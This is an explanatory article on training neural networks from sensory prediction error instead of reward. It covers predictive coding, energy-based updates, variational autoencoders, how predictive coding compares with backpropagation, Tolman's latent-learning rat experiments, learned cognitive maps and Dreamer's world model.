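# Learning from sensory prediction error instead of reward

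## What does it mean to learn from prediction alone?

Learning from sensory prediction error trains a neural network to predict its sensory input by reducing the difference between its predictions and the real input. Nobody has to label any behaviour as good or bad. This approach is usually contrasted with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and is trained to take well-rewarded actions more often. Researchers mostly classify the prediction approach as self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the data. For example, the network can fill in a hidden part of a recording, and its output is then compared with the original. Large language models get most of their early training this way, on text, and the same method works on video, sound, touch or the joint angles of a robot arm.

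Part of the interest in learning from prediction alone comes from AI safety. Reward functions often fail to capture what their designers want, and a system without one seems to avoid this problem. Whether it does depends largely on what "no reward" means and on what the system has to do after training.

### A robot with a camera and a touch sensor

A small wheeled robot might have a camera and one touch sensor on its bumper. The camera delivers colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers per image. The touch sensor delivers one number, 0 for no contact and 1 for contact. Each stream is a sensory channel, and oₜ is everything that both channels deliver at time step t.

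An encoder is the part of the network that turns oₜ into a much shorter list of perhaps 200 numbers, zₜ, called the representation or latent. Training, not an engineer, determines what each number stands for. One might end up tracking the distance to the nearest wall, while another tracks nothing a person could name. A decoder turns zₜ back into an image and a touch reading.

The policy is a separate part that turns the representation into motor commands such as "forward" or "turn left". A robot can have an encoder and a decoder without a policy, but then somebody has to drive it.

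### Loss and reward

A loss is a number that training lowers by adjusting the network's weights, the internal settings that determine its output. The simplest one for the robot is a reconstruction loss, which measures how far the decoded input lies from the real one:

L = ‖oₜ − ôₜ‖², where ôₜ = decoder(encoder(oₜ)).

The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the input numbers and the corresponding outputs. If the bumper is against a wall, so that the sensor reads 1, and the decoder outputs 0.2, the error is 0.8 and adds 0.64 to the loss. The error's sign shows that the output was too low, and a training algorithm can use this to compute which way to adjust each weight. The camera image from the same instant gives another 12,288 signed errors.

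A reward carries much less information per step. Suppose the designers want the robot to find its charger, and supply +1 whenever it docks and 0 otherwise. The robot turns left, wanders about, and gets 0. Nothing in that zero reveals whether turning right would have gone better, so the robot has to try turning right. What training increases is the expected total

E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and π is the policy. The subscript π is there because the policy affects which rewards turn up in the first place.

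Prediction error and reward differ mainly in whether the system's behaviour can affect what is scored. When a system learns to predict a recording, the target is fixed before training starts, so changing the weights can improve the prediction but can't alter the recording. When a system learns from reward, its own behaviour produces the events that the reward function scores. Training can therefore reinforce any behaviour that gets a high reward, including behaviour that nobody intended.

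Putting a minus sign in front of a loss turns it into a score to increase, and people sometimes describe "fill in the hidden part" as the reward of a self-supervised system. One could therefore object that the distinction between prediction error and reward is only notation, but the sign doesn't change what the number can influence. As long as the score only adjusts the weights that produce guesses, and the recording stays fixed, the system can improve its score only by guessing better.

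That stops being true when training also uses the prediction error to adjust the policy. A robot rewarded for low prediction error could score well by parking in front of a blank wall. This score is an intrinsic reward, because the learner computes it from its own state and is trained to act in ways that increase it. The +1 at the charger is an extrinsic reward, because it comes from outside the learner.

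Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward designers wrote and what they wanted. A system can then score highly on the written reward while doing something its designers would reject.

### Three jobs for a training signal

Some descriptions of these systems call prediction error the "sole learning guide". The phrase is ambiguous because it could mean that a system uses prediction error alone to shape its representations, to decide which data to gather, to choose actions, or to do any combination of these.

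In the modest case, prediction error shapes representations. An engineer drives the robot around a flat by remote control for a week, saves the log, and trains an encoder and a decoder on it overnight. Prediction error alone determines how the 200 numbers represent the flat. It seems fair to call it the sole guide here, although the engineer chose the route, the camera and the number 200, which will all affect what the network learns.

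If the robot drives itself and collects its own training data, it needs some way to choose the kitchen over another trip down the same corridor. If it goes wherever its prediction error has been large, the claim now includes the idea that a large error marks a place worth visiting. That could easily be wrong. Leaves blowing about outside a window would produce plenty of error and might teach the robot very little about the flat.

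Suppose the robot is then asked to put a cup on the table. A perfect predictor could forecast the cup on the table and the cup in pieces on the floor with equal accuracy, but neither forecast contains a reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Anyone who wants prediction error to be the sole guide for choosing actions has to explain where the preference comes from, or argue that the robot can do without one. The version in which prediction error alone guides action also matters most to the safety claim, at least for systems that act as well as observe.

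Gathering data and choosing actions are easy to confuse because both move the robot. Gathering data succeeds if the robot's model is better afterwards, while choosing actions succeeds if the flat ends up in a particular state. Evidence that prediction error helps shape representations is weak evidence that it can do either. The sections below test the three claims in turn.

### Reconstructing the present and predicting the future

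The reconstruction loss above compares the output with input that the encoder has already received. The task is only hard because everything has to pass through 200 numbers on the way. Prediction of future input is a different task:

ôₜ₊₁ = decoder(predictor(zₜ, aₜ)),

where aₜ is the motor command at step t, and the loss compares ôₜ₊₁ with the input that arrives one step later. A predictor of this kind is a world model, meaning a model of how observations or representations change over time, usually given actions.

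Reconstruction and prediction losses both compare a guess with recorded input, and people often call both "learning by prediction", but they require different knowledge. To reconstruct an image of a corridor, the representation needs to encode how the corridor looks, but not the kitchen around the corner. It must encode something about what lies to the left if it is to predict the image that follows a left turn. Shuffling the frames in the log leaves the total reconstruction loss unchanged, but each frame no longer helps predict the next.

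Gornet (2027), in *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping*, gives a neat account of what the order of the frames adds. Picture an agent on a square grid that moves at most one cell per step. It never receives its coordinates, only an observation from whichever cell it occupies. Write d for the shortest walking distance between two cells, and sₜ for the agent's cell at step t. Then

d(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ) ≤ k.

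Two observations made three time steps apart must come from cells no more than three moves apart. Closeness in time therefore implies closeness in space on any path, with or without a reward. The converse is false, as Gornet points out, because an agent that walks in a loop makes observations from the same cell at widely separated times.

The thesis also describes a cylinder version of the grid, in which one dimension wraps round. Each single step looks the same on the cylinder as on the flat grid, so the difference only shows on a path long enough to go all the way round. Gornet argues that a function able to generate the observations along every path must recover the layout, provided that different paths always give different sequences of observations, though individual places may look identical. This result is about ideal functions, and experiments are needed to show whether a trained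 network comes close to one.

Gornet's title uses "predictive coding" in the loose sense, to mean predicting future observations from past ones. This sense covers any training on sensory prediction, regardless of the network's internal structure. In the strict sense, the term refers to a particular kind of layered network, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and the mismatch travels back up. The network both interprets its input and learns by reducing these local errors. Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex is the standard example. An ordinary network that learns to predict the next video frame is predictive coding only in the loose sense. People often confuse the two senses, which does some harm, because evidence that the cortex passes errors between its layers wouldn't show that a video predictor works like a cortex.

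### Rats in a maze without food

The idea that an animal can learn a layout without reward is much older than these networks. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment with hungry rats in a maze full of blind alleys. Many of their contemporaries believed that learning depends on reinforcement, a consequence, such as food, that strengthens the behaviour it follows.

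In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, each rat ran the maze once a day, according to Macmillan's textbook caption *Latent learning of a maze*. One group got food at the end of every successful run, a second group never got food, and a third got food only from day 11 onwards. Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that if learning required reinforcement, the third group should have been near the start of its learning on day 11, and should then have improved about as slowly as the first group had at the beginning.

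The late-fed rats matched the always-fed rats by day 12, after a single rewarded run, and Ormrod notes that they went on to do slightly better. The always-fed group had improved steadily throughout. The never-fed group improved a little over the 17 days covered by Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, another textbook caption.

The error counts are less certain than the shape of the curves. UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a classroom exercise, gives an average of more than 15 errors a trial for rats never fed in the maze, and its quiz lists 16 and 5 wrong turns among the possible answers for trial 12. These may not be raw counts, because some redrawn versions of the error curves multiply the counts by a constant. Tufts' *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a course handout on the same experiment, plots running time multiplied by five, over 22 days instead of 17. The overnight drop on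 day 12 doesn't depend on the scale.

Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that reinforcement affects performance but not learning. The rats had formed a representation of the maze during ten days of wandering without reward, and the food then influenced which actions they chose. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim and, if anything, counts against the ambitious one. Without the food, the late-fed rats would presumably have kept entering blind alleys like the never-fed group, whatever they had learned.

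Even the modest reading is open to doubt. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. The review's list of persistent errors includes the claims that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needed no reinforcement, and that behavioural theories couldn't account for the results. An empty goal box rules out food as a reinforcer, but leaving the maze might also be reinforcing, and the small improvement in the never-fed group is compatible with that.

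The 1930 result also doesn't establish that the rats had anything like a map. The best-known evidence for a map comes from Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), who blocked the alley that rats had learned to take to food and offered them 18 others. According to Ormrod, the rats most often chose an alley that headed more or less straight for the food, and few took the alleys next to the blocked one. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves ran a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat this result and found poor replicability and little evidence that animals take the shortcut. This doesn't undermine latent learning, which only requires that the rats learned something useful about the maze before the food arrived.

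The maze data also don't show how the rats learned. They may have predicted what was around each corner and corrected their errors, or they may have learned in some other way. Tolman did think that expectations mattered, but some of the evidence he cited concerned expectations about food. In an experiment by Elliott that Ormrod describes, rats that ran for bran mash were faster than rats that ran for sunflower seeds. When Elliott switched the bran-mash rats to seeds on the tenth day, they slowed down until they were slower than the rats that had been getting seeds all along. This is an error in predicted reward, which a robot with no reward can't make, so the robot has to learn from the difference between the image or touch reading it predicted and the one it received.

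## How does a prediction error train a network?

A prediction error can change a network's latents, which describe the current input, and its weights, which carry over to the next one. In the robot's autoencoder from the previous section, the encoder computes the latents in a single pass, so the error changes only the weights. A predictive coding network in the strict sense uses the error to change both. It first adjusts its latents until they predict the input about as well as the current weights allow, and then it changes the weights slightly.

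### Rao and Ballard's network

Rao and Ballard's 1999 network has three levels. The lowest level holds the image. The middle level has three modules with 32 latents each, and each module covers a 16 by 16 pixel patch that overlaps its neighbour's. The top level is one module of 128 latents that covers all three patches, an area of 16 by 26 pixels.

Each middle module multiplies its 32 latents by a weight matrix to predict the 256 pixels of its patch. The top module predicts the 96 latents of the middle level in the same way. Separate error units compute the difference between each prediction and the actual values and send it back up to the level that made the prediction.

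When a new patch arrives, the latents have arbitrary values and the errors are large. The pixel errors then push each middle-level latent towards a value that predicts the patch better, while the top-down prediction pulls it towards the predicted value. The top-level latents change too, and the cycle repeats until all the latents settle. The weights change more slowly, by a small amount for each patch.

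After the network had trained on several thousand patches from natural images, the middle level's weights looked like edges and bars at various angles, although nobody had labelled any edges. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to similar patterns. The images were static, so the network was reconstructing the current image rather than predicting the next one. Rao and Ballard describe an extension with extra weights that predict the next latents from the current ones, but they didn't use it in these simulations.

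Rao and Ballard's main evidence that the cortex does something similar is endstopping, in which a neuron responds strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one. Some cortical neurons do this, and so did 28 of the 32 error units in the model's central module. In natural images a short bar is usually part of a longer one, so the model's top level predicts long bars well and isolated short bars badly. When Rao and Ballard disabled the top-down connections, only 5 units still showed endstopping. This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle how the cortex works. Rao and Ballard point out that inhibition between neighbouring neurons could replace some of the feedback in their equations.

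### One energy, two updates

Both updates come from one quantity, the energy, which the network lowers. The smallest useful example has one input number x, one latent z and one weight w:

F = (x − wz)² / 2σ² + z² / 2.

The prediction is wz, and ε = x − wz is the prediction error. The variance σ² is the amount of noise the designers assume in the input, and its inverse 1/σ² is the precision. The second term comes from the prior, which is the distribution of latent values expected before any input arrives. This prior is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a latent far from 0 adds energy. Up to a constant, F is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of x and z, so the latent with the lowest energy is the most probable one given the input.

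Inference lowers F by changing z while w stays fixed:

Δz ∝ −∂F/∂z = wε/σ² − z.

Learning lowers F by changing w once z has settled:

Δw ∝ −∂F/∂w = εz/σ².

A connection's weight changes by the error at one end times the latent at the other, scaled by the precision. Calculating this change requires no information from elsewhere in the network. Rao and Ballard's updates have the same form, but use vectors and matrices and add a term for the influence of the level above.

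Suppose x = 2, w = 1 and σ² = 1, and the latent z starts at 0. With an inference step of 0.25, z moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, halving its distance to 1 each time, and settles at 1. The error there is 1 rather than 0 because the prior pulls z down as hard as the error pushes it up.

A weight step of 0.1 then adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 to w, which gives w = 1.1. With z still at 1, the error is 0.9. When inference runs again, z drops to about 0.995 and the error rises slightly to about 0.905. The error rises because the network lowers the sum of the two terms, and the drop in z reduces the prior term by more than it increases the error term.

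If training continued on this one input, w would grow without limit while z shrank towards 0, because a huge weight times a tiny latent predicts 2 with almost no energy. Rao and Ballard's energy includes a penalty on large weights, which prevents this.

### How much should each channel count?

Now let the same latent predict two channels, both with weight 1. Say that z stands loosely for how near a wall is, and that the robot's camera channel delivers a 2 while its touch channel delivers a 0. The energy has one squared-error term per channel, and the latent settles at

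z = (2π_c + 0π_t) / (π_c + π_t + 1),

where π_c and π_t are the precisions of camera and touch, and the 1 comes from the prior. If both variances are 1, z = 2/3, or about 0.67. If the touch channel has a variance of 0.25, its precision is 4 and z = 2/6, or about 0.33.

Both cases use the same readings and weights, but the change in assumed noise halves the network's estimate. The precisions also scale the weight updates, so they affect what the network learns as well as what it infers.

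Even in a system that has no reward, someone has to decide how much each kind of error should count, because no weighting is neutral. The robot's camera delivers 12,288 numbers per step and its bumper delivers one, so if every number has variance 1, the network could ignore the bumper with almost no effect on the total error. Units also affect the weighting, since rescaling the touch reading from 0–1 to 0–100 would multiply its squared errors by 10,000.

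*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) describes a robot controller that predicts camera features and proprioception, meaning joint angles and the state of the gripper. Its loss divides each channel's squared error by the number of values in that channel, multiplies the vision and proprioception errors by separate weights, and adds a penalty for latents that stray from their prior. While the robot is working, the network's weights stay fixed, and observations affect its internal state only through prediction errors, which correct the latents.

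The controller has only 0.68 million trainable parameters and succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on the three short-horizon parts of LIBERO, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks. When Sawada and Kasahara removed sensory error channels, the effects of vision and proprioception varied by task, which suggests that no single weighting of the channels is best for every task. Their training also includes an imitation loss, which penalizes differences from demonstrated actions, so the controller didn't learn what to do from sensory prediction alone.

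The network can learn the precisions, 1/σ². *Backprop-Free Reinforcement Learning with Active Neural Generative Coding* (Ororbia and Mali, 2022) mentions a learnable precision matrix as an option but uses a fixed scale. Learning σ² requires adding the term ½ ln σ² to the energy, because otherwise the network could make any error contribute almost nothing by assuming enormous noise. With that term, the best variance for a channel equals its mean squared error.

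Learned precision therefore measures how predictable a channel is, which can differ greatly from how important it is. Suppose the robot touches something in 1% of its time steps and the network always predicts 0.01. The mean squared error is 0.0099, so the touch channel gets a precision of about 101, and the error on each rare touch is weighted heavily. The designers may want that. But if a disconnected sensor always reads 0, its precision would grow without limit, which they presumably don't want.

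### From settling to an encoder

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, has a closely related objective but doesn't need to settle. Its encoder maps the input straight to a distribution q over latents, usually a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The loss is

L = E_q[(x − wz)² / 2σ²] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first part is the reconstruction term, averaged over latents drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For one latent with a standard normal prior, it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The m²/2 is the prior term from the energy above, and the remaining terms account for uncertainty, which the single settled value of z left out.

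For x = 2 and w = 1, the best mean is m = 1, the same value that inference settled on, and the best variance is s² = 0.5. The variance also keeps the weight from growing without limit, because the expected squared error is (x − wm)² + w²s², and a large weight magnifies any uncertainty left in the latent. When the VAE is trained on the single input x = 2 with σ² = 1, its loss is lowest at w = √3, or about 1.73.

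*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder whose encoder summarises an agent's history and whose decoders predict the next observation and the next reward. A separate policy network, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses actions from the summary, but its training signal never reaches the encoder. Prediction errors alone shape the representation, although they include errors in predicting reward. The title uses "predictive coding" loosely, because the encoder does not repeatedly update its activity until it settles.

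### Three things to predict

x can come from different sources under the same energy. Designers mostly use the input that the network has just received, a hidden part of that input, or the next input.

A network learns from predicting the same input it receives only if copying that input is difficult. The robot's limit of 200 latents makes copying difficult, and a strong prior can do the same.

With masking, the network infers its latents from the visible part of the input and then predicts the hidden part. If the touch reading is hidden in the two-channel example with equal variances, the network infers z from the camera's reading of 2 alone. z settles at 1, so the network predicts 1 for touch. The real reading is 0, the error is −1, and a step of 0.1 lowers the touch weight from 1 to 0.9. When both channels were visible, z moved to 0.67 to accommodate the touch reading. z can't adjust to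 a hidden reading, so the network can predict it well only by learning how the channels relate. Masked autoencoders apply this to images by hiding patches of pixels.

In next-input prediction, the hidden part is the future, as in the robot's world model. Masking the whole last frame of a recording gives the network the same task, so these targets overlap.

### Is predictive coding just backpropagation?

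Backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks, starts with the error at the output and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how the loss depends on every weight. This is efficient on ordinary computers, but it needs a separate backward pass through the whole network in a fixed order, and it's hard to see how a brain would do that. Predictive coding only needs neighbouring layers to exchange predictions and errors, so people want to know whether it can produce the same weight changes.

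Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, trace the comparison to Whittington and Bogacz, who turned the network round in 2017. In Rao and Ballard's version, high levels predict low ones, down to the image. In the reversed version, predictions run from the image to a label such as "cat", as in an ordinary classifier. Training holds the image fixed at one end and the correct label at the other, and the layers between them settle to minimise

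½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²,

where hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is what the layer before it predicts. The mismatch that starts everything moving is a classification error, so this is strict predictive coding without sensory prediction. Most of the work on backpropagation and on scaling uses this reversed version.

When the activities have settled, the errors satisfy

εₖ = Jₖᵀ εₖ₊₁,

where Jₖ contains the derivatives of the next layer's prediction with respect to hₖ. Backpropagation passes errors back by the same rule, and Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, describe this as the familiar result that predictive coding reproduces backpropagation's error signals at equilibrium. It's only approximately true in general, because the activities have moved away from their original values by the time they settle.

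A chain with one hidden unit shows how predictive coding differs from backpropagation. Suppose the input and the target are both 1, and both weights are 0.5. A forward pass gives a hidden activity of 0.5, an output of 0.25 and an output error of 0.75. Backpropagation sends 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 back to the hidden unit. In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles at 0.8, which leaves an output error of 0.6 and a hidden error of 0.3. The hidden error still equals the output error times the weight between the two units (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), but both errors are smaller than in backpropagation. With a step size of 1, backpropagation would change each weight by 0.375, while predictive coding would change the weight nearer the input by 0.3 and the weight nearer the output by 0.48.

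The two agree exactly if the network keeps the forward-pass predictions and derivatives fixed while the errors settle. Millidge and colleagues relied on this assumption in 2020 when they extended the result from chains of layers to arbitrary computation graphs. The assumption is mathematically convenient, but the network has to keep the old values while its activities change, which weakens its biological appeal.

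In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) nudge the output towards the correct label with a small strength β instead of fixing it there. They let the activities settle, then divide the resulting weight gradient by β. As β goes to 0, the result approaches the backpropagation gradient. Their best version nudges once towards the label and once away from it, and takes the difference, which cancels part of the remaining error in the gradient.

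*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that in linear networks, under suitable scaling, the gradients computed after the network settles converge to backpropagation's when the network is much wider than it is deep. In the paper's experiments, the two sets of gradients also agreed closely at large width in nonlinear networks, including transformers.

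Seely and Gould add a running total of past errors to each layer, and this total feeds back into the layer's activity. In the small example above, this pushes the hidden activity back to 0.5, while the total settles at a magnitude of 0.375, the same signal that backpropagation would have sent. They prove that their method, PC-ALM, matches backpropagation exactly in linear networks, and they test it on nonlinear ones.

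Exact agreement with backpropagation may not be the right goal. Seely and Gould cite work suggesting that letting activities settle before changing weights provides useful information that backpropagation lacks, and they say that PC-ALM loses this information when it converges. Still, the results show that local prediction errors can replace a global backward pass under known conditions.

### How far do strict predictive coding networks scale?

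According to Seely and Gould, Pinchetti and colleagues' benchmark showed that predictive coding matches backpropagation on small and medium image-classification tasks but does much worse in deeper networks. Kerjan and colleagues cite Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph dataset, as an example of how far predictive coding networks had progressed.

Depth is a problem because the output error travels back one layer per inference step and shrinks on the way. Mohammadi and Ororbia explain that the first correction to reach a layer is proportional to λ raised to the number of layers it has crossed, where λ is the inference step size. With λ = 0.1, the first correction to reach a layer ten layers from the output is scaled by 10⁻¹⁰. More inference steps help but take time, and in very deep networks inference usually has to stop long before the network settles.

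In 2025 Innocenti, Achour and Buckley introduced μPC, which rescales the weights according to the network's depth, and used it to train networks of more than 100 layers on simple image tasks. Mohammadi and Ororbia question whether all those layers were learning, because μPC networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal past intermediate layers, so the network can do well even if many of its layers hardly change. They found that in a 64-layer μPC network, the error needed thousands of inference steps to reach the early layers. Their own method sends the output error directly to selected hidden layers and uses no forward skip connections. It trained networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images).

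*SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) compares several methods after a single pass through the training data. The table gives their test accuracy on MNIST in per cent. Width is the number of units per layer, or per node in SpatialPC. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | Width 8 | Width 32 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 38.8 | 87.8 | 93.4 |
| Standard predictive coding | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
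| μPC | 18.7 | 61.0 | 84.1 |
| PC-ALM | 37.9 | 85.8 | 92.3 |
| SpatialPC | 83.0 | 89.8 | 92.7 |

The first four rows are chains of 128 layers. Standard predictive coding learned nothing at that depth, while PC-ALM came within about two points of backpropagation at every width shown. But PC-ALM took 256 inference steps for every batch of examples, because Seely and Gould use two steps per layer.

SpatialPC's lead in the narrow networks is less impressive than it looks, because its network is effectively much shallower than the chains in the table. Prada and colleagues arrange 256 nodes on a grid with shortcuts, so an error can reach every node in far fewer steps than in a chain. The longest path through the grid has 255 connections, but the network runs for only 32 rounds, so its output can only depend on paths with fewer than 32 connections. The layout does address a real constraint, though.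 If units can only communicate with their neighbours, no local learning rule can get information from one end of a chain to the other without passing it through every unit in between.

All the results in the table come from small greyscale images. The strongest result on realistic images is by Kerjan and colleagues, who trained a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, close to the 12.2% for the same kind of network trained with backpropagation. But 10 layers isn't deep, and the network learned from labels. Kerjan and colleagues also ran it on ordinary graphics processors, and they say it's unclear whether special hardware could run it efficiently.

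Strict predictive coding is still a research programme and not a practical replacement for backpropagation. Almost all large networks that learn from video or other sensory data use backpropagation.

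## What do networks learn this way without reward?

Almost all the networks in this section train by ordinary backpropagation and do predictive coding only in the loose sense. They provide the best evidence so far for the modest claim that prediction error can shape useful representations. In every case, something other than prediction error determined which data the network received, and one prominent algorithm, Dreamer, also used reward to learn which actions to take.

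### A map from predicting the next view

In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) tested whether a network could learn the layout of a place by predicting the next camera image. They built a landscape of 40 by 65 blocks in the video game Minecraft, with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. A script chose random destinations and walked an agent to each one by the most direct path, which produced 82,630 training samples.

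An encoder turns each image into latents, an attention layer combines them with the latents of earlier images, and a decoder predicts the next image. The network never received coordinates or a reward. To find out what its latents contained, Gornet and Thomson trained a separate network to estimate the agent's position from them. Only this second network needed the true coordinates for training.

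The position estimates were off by 5.04 blocks on average, and 80% were within 7.3 blocks. Gornet and Thomson also trained an autoencoder on single images, and 80% of the estimates from its latents were within 13.1 blocks. A low pixel error evidently doesn't guarantee a good map, since the autoencoder had a much lower image error (0.039 against 0.094). Its lower error is unsurprising because it only had to reproduce an image it had already received.

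A second environment was a ring of five rooms, coloured red, green, red, blue and yellow, in which the two red rooms looked identical. The autoencoder confused them because it encodes each image separately, so identical images produce identical latents. The predictor's latents gave the position to within 0.07 blocks on average, including in the red rooms. An agent going clockwise enters one red room from yellow and the other from green, so the earlier images identify which red room it is in.

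The predictor differs from the autoencoder in both its target and its input, which includes a history of images. When Gornet and Thomson estimated positions from the predictor's encoder alone, before the attention layer, the errors were about as high as the autoencoder's. The map therefore depends on combining images over time. A fairer comparison would use a network that receives the same history but only has to reconstruct the latest image.

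Many latents were active only in one patch of the landscape, covering about 10% of it on average. This resembles place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location, although Gornet and Thomson caution that the resemblance could be an artefact of simplified inputs. A linear formula could estimate the direction from one place to another using the pattern of active latents at each, with a mean error of about 31 degrees. An agent could use this to navigate, but in these experiments the script controlled all movement.

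Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, used such a map for planning. Their network learns to predict the next observation through local weight changes, and its map also encodes how actions relate to observations. The network learns the map without a teacher, but someone still has to supply the goal. The map's geometry indicates roughly which action leads towards a distant goal, and they report that this works almost as well as the best offline planning algorithms.

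Other designers supply part of the geometry themselves, though the network still trains without reward. *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) adds a second output that predicts relative position, and ties it to a geometric constraint based on the agent's own movement.

### When do observations determine the layout?

Gornet's thesis turns its argument about ideal functions into a theorem with exact conditions. The theorem treats the environment as a graph, in which the points are places and the links are possible moves. A model that generates exactly the same observation sequences as the real environment must have a graph with the same structure, provided that both graphs meet three conditions:

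1. The paths cover every place and every move.
2. The first observation on a path identifies the starting place, and the places reachable in one move from any given place all look different from each other.
3. No two places have the same set of possible future observation sequences.

The proof matches the two graphs path by path. Under the second condition, the first observation determines the starting place and each later observation determines the next move, so every sequence of observations belongs to exactly one path in each graph. The proof then pairs the paths that have the same sequence, along with the places on them. The third condition ensures that a place gets the same partner whichever path leads to it.

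If the doors in a very long hotel corridor repeat in the order red, green, blue, a model that represents the corridor as a ring of three doors will predict every observation correctly. Gornet gives the same example on a grid, where a repeating pattern makes a flat world indistinguishable from a cylinder. More training on the same observations can't correct the model's map, because the prediction error is already zero.

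The second condition covers the ring with two red rooms only if no two starting places look the same, so paths could not start from matching spots in both rooms.

Gornet introduces reward only when the agent has to plan. A designer puts a reward at a goal, and the algorithm spreads its value backwards through the learned map:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where V(s) is the value of place s, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. If entering the goal earns 1 and γ = 0.9, places one, two and three moves away have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent reaches the goal by always moving to a higher value. Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats learned in the same order, with the layout first and the food afterwards.

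### Dreamer's world model

Dreamer is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a world model and then trains its policy inside that model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran its third version with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. These tasks are a harder test of the representations than a position readout, because the agent has to act on them.

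At each step the model computes

- a recurrent state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which summarises the past;
- a guess at the next latents, ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ), before the new input arrives;
- the actual latents, zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), which the encoder produces from the new input.

The symbol ~ means that the network samples from a distribution. A decoder then reconstructs the pixels of the current observation oₜ from hₜ and zₜ. Two more outputs predict the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ that indicates whether the episode continues. Dreamer predicts future latents rather than future pixels.

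Its loss at each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep,

with

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ),

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]),

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]).

The three parts of L_pred penalise errors in predicting the input, the reward and the continuation flag. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the guessed latents and the actual ones. They differ in where they apply sg (stop-gradient), which makes training treat whatever is in its brackets as fixed. L_dyn trains the guess to match the encoder's latents, while L_rep, at a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce latents that are easier to guess.

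A gap of 3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) adds 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 to the loss. If the gap falls to 0.8, both terms stay at their floor of 1 and no longer affect the weights, so training concentrates on L_pred. Without the floor, the encoder could shrink the gap by giving every image the same latents, which would be easy to predict but useless.

Hafner and colleagues' trained model can predict video of a maze and a four-legged robot. Given five images and the list of actions from a video that wasn't in the training data, it generated the next 45 frames without any further images.

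A policy network called the actor, separate from the world model, chooses Dreamer's actions. Dreamer trains it on sequences imagined by the world model. The reward predictor estimates the reward at each step, and another network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond the 16 imagined steps. Training adjusts the actor to increase the discounted total of these rewards, with γ = 0.997. Every Dreamer run found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps, but the environment gave rewards for milestones along the way. Because Dreamer learns to act from extrinsic reward, its success is evidence only about representations.

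### Which errors shape Dreamer's representation?

Reward also appears in the world model's own loss, so it could be responsible for the good representations too. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks with two altered versions of Dreamer. One blocked the reward and value predictions from changing the representations, and the other blocked the reconstruction errors from doing so.

In experiments, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning from reconstructing its sensory input, whereas most earlier reinforcement learning algorithms depend mainly on errors in predicting reward and value. Variants such as Dreamer-CDP predict learned features instead of reconstructing pixels.

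*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports an ablation of the previous version on 55 Atari games. When reward errors no longer shaped the representations, scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed about the same on 18. Removing the only task-specific part of the signal therefore did fairly little harm.

*HarmonyDream* found that Dreamer needed much less experience to learn a task when the reward loss had a larger weight. It attributes this to the loss for predicting observations, which otherwise dominates the world model's training. Reward errors may therefore contain useful information about what to represent, and Dreamer's default weighting may leave much of it unused. The 2025 ablation shows that reconstruction matters more than reward under the default weights, but this doesn't establish that reward adds little in general.

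Another problem with treating the ablation as learning without reward is that reward still affected the training data. Even in the version whose representations learned nothing from reward errors, reward trained the actor that collected the data. An agent that gets better at Minecraft will reach caves and ores that a random one rarely finds, and the world model then trains on those images.

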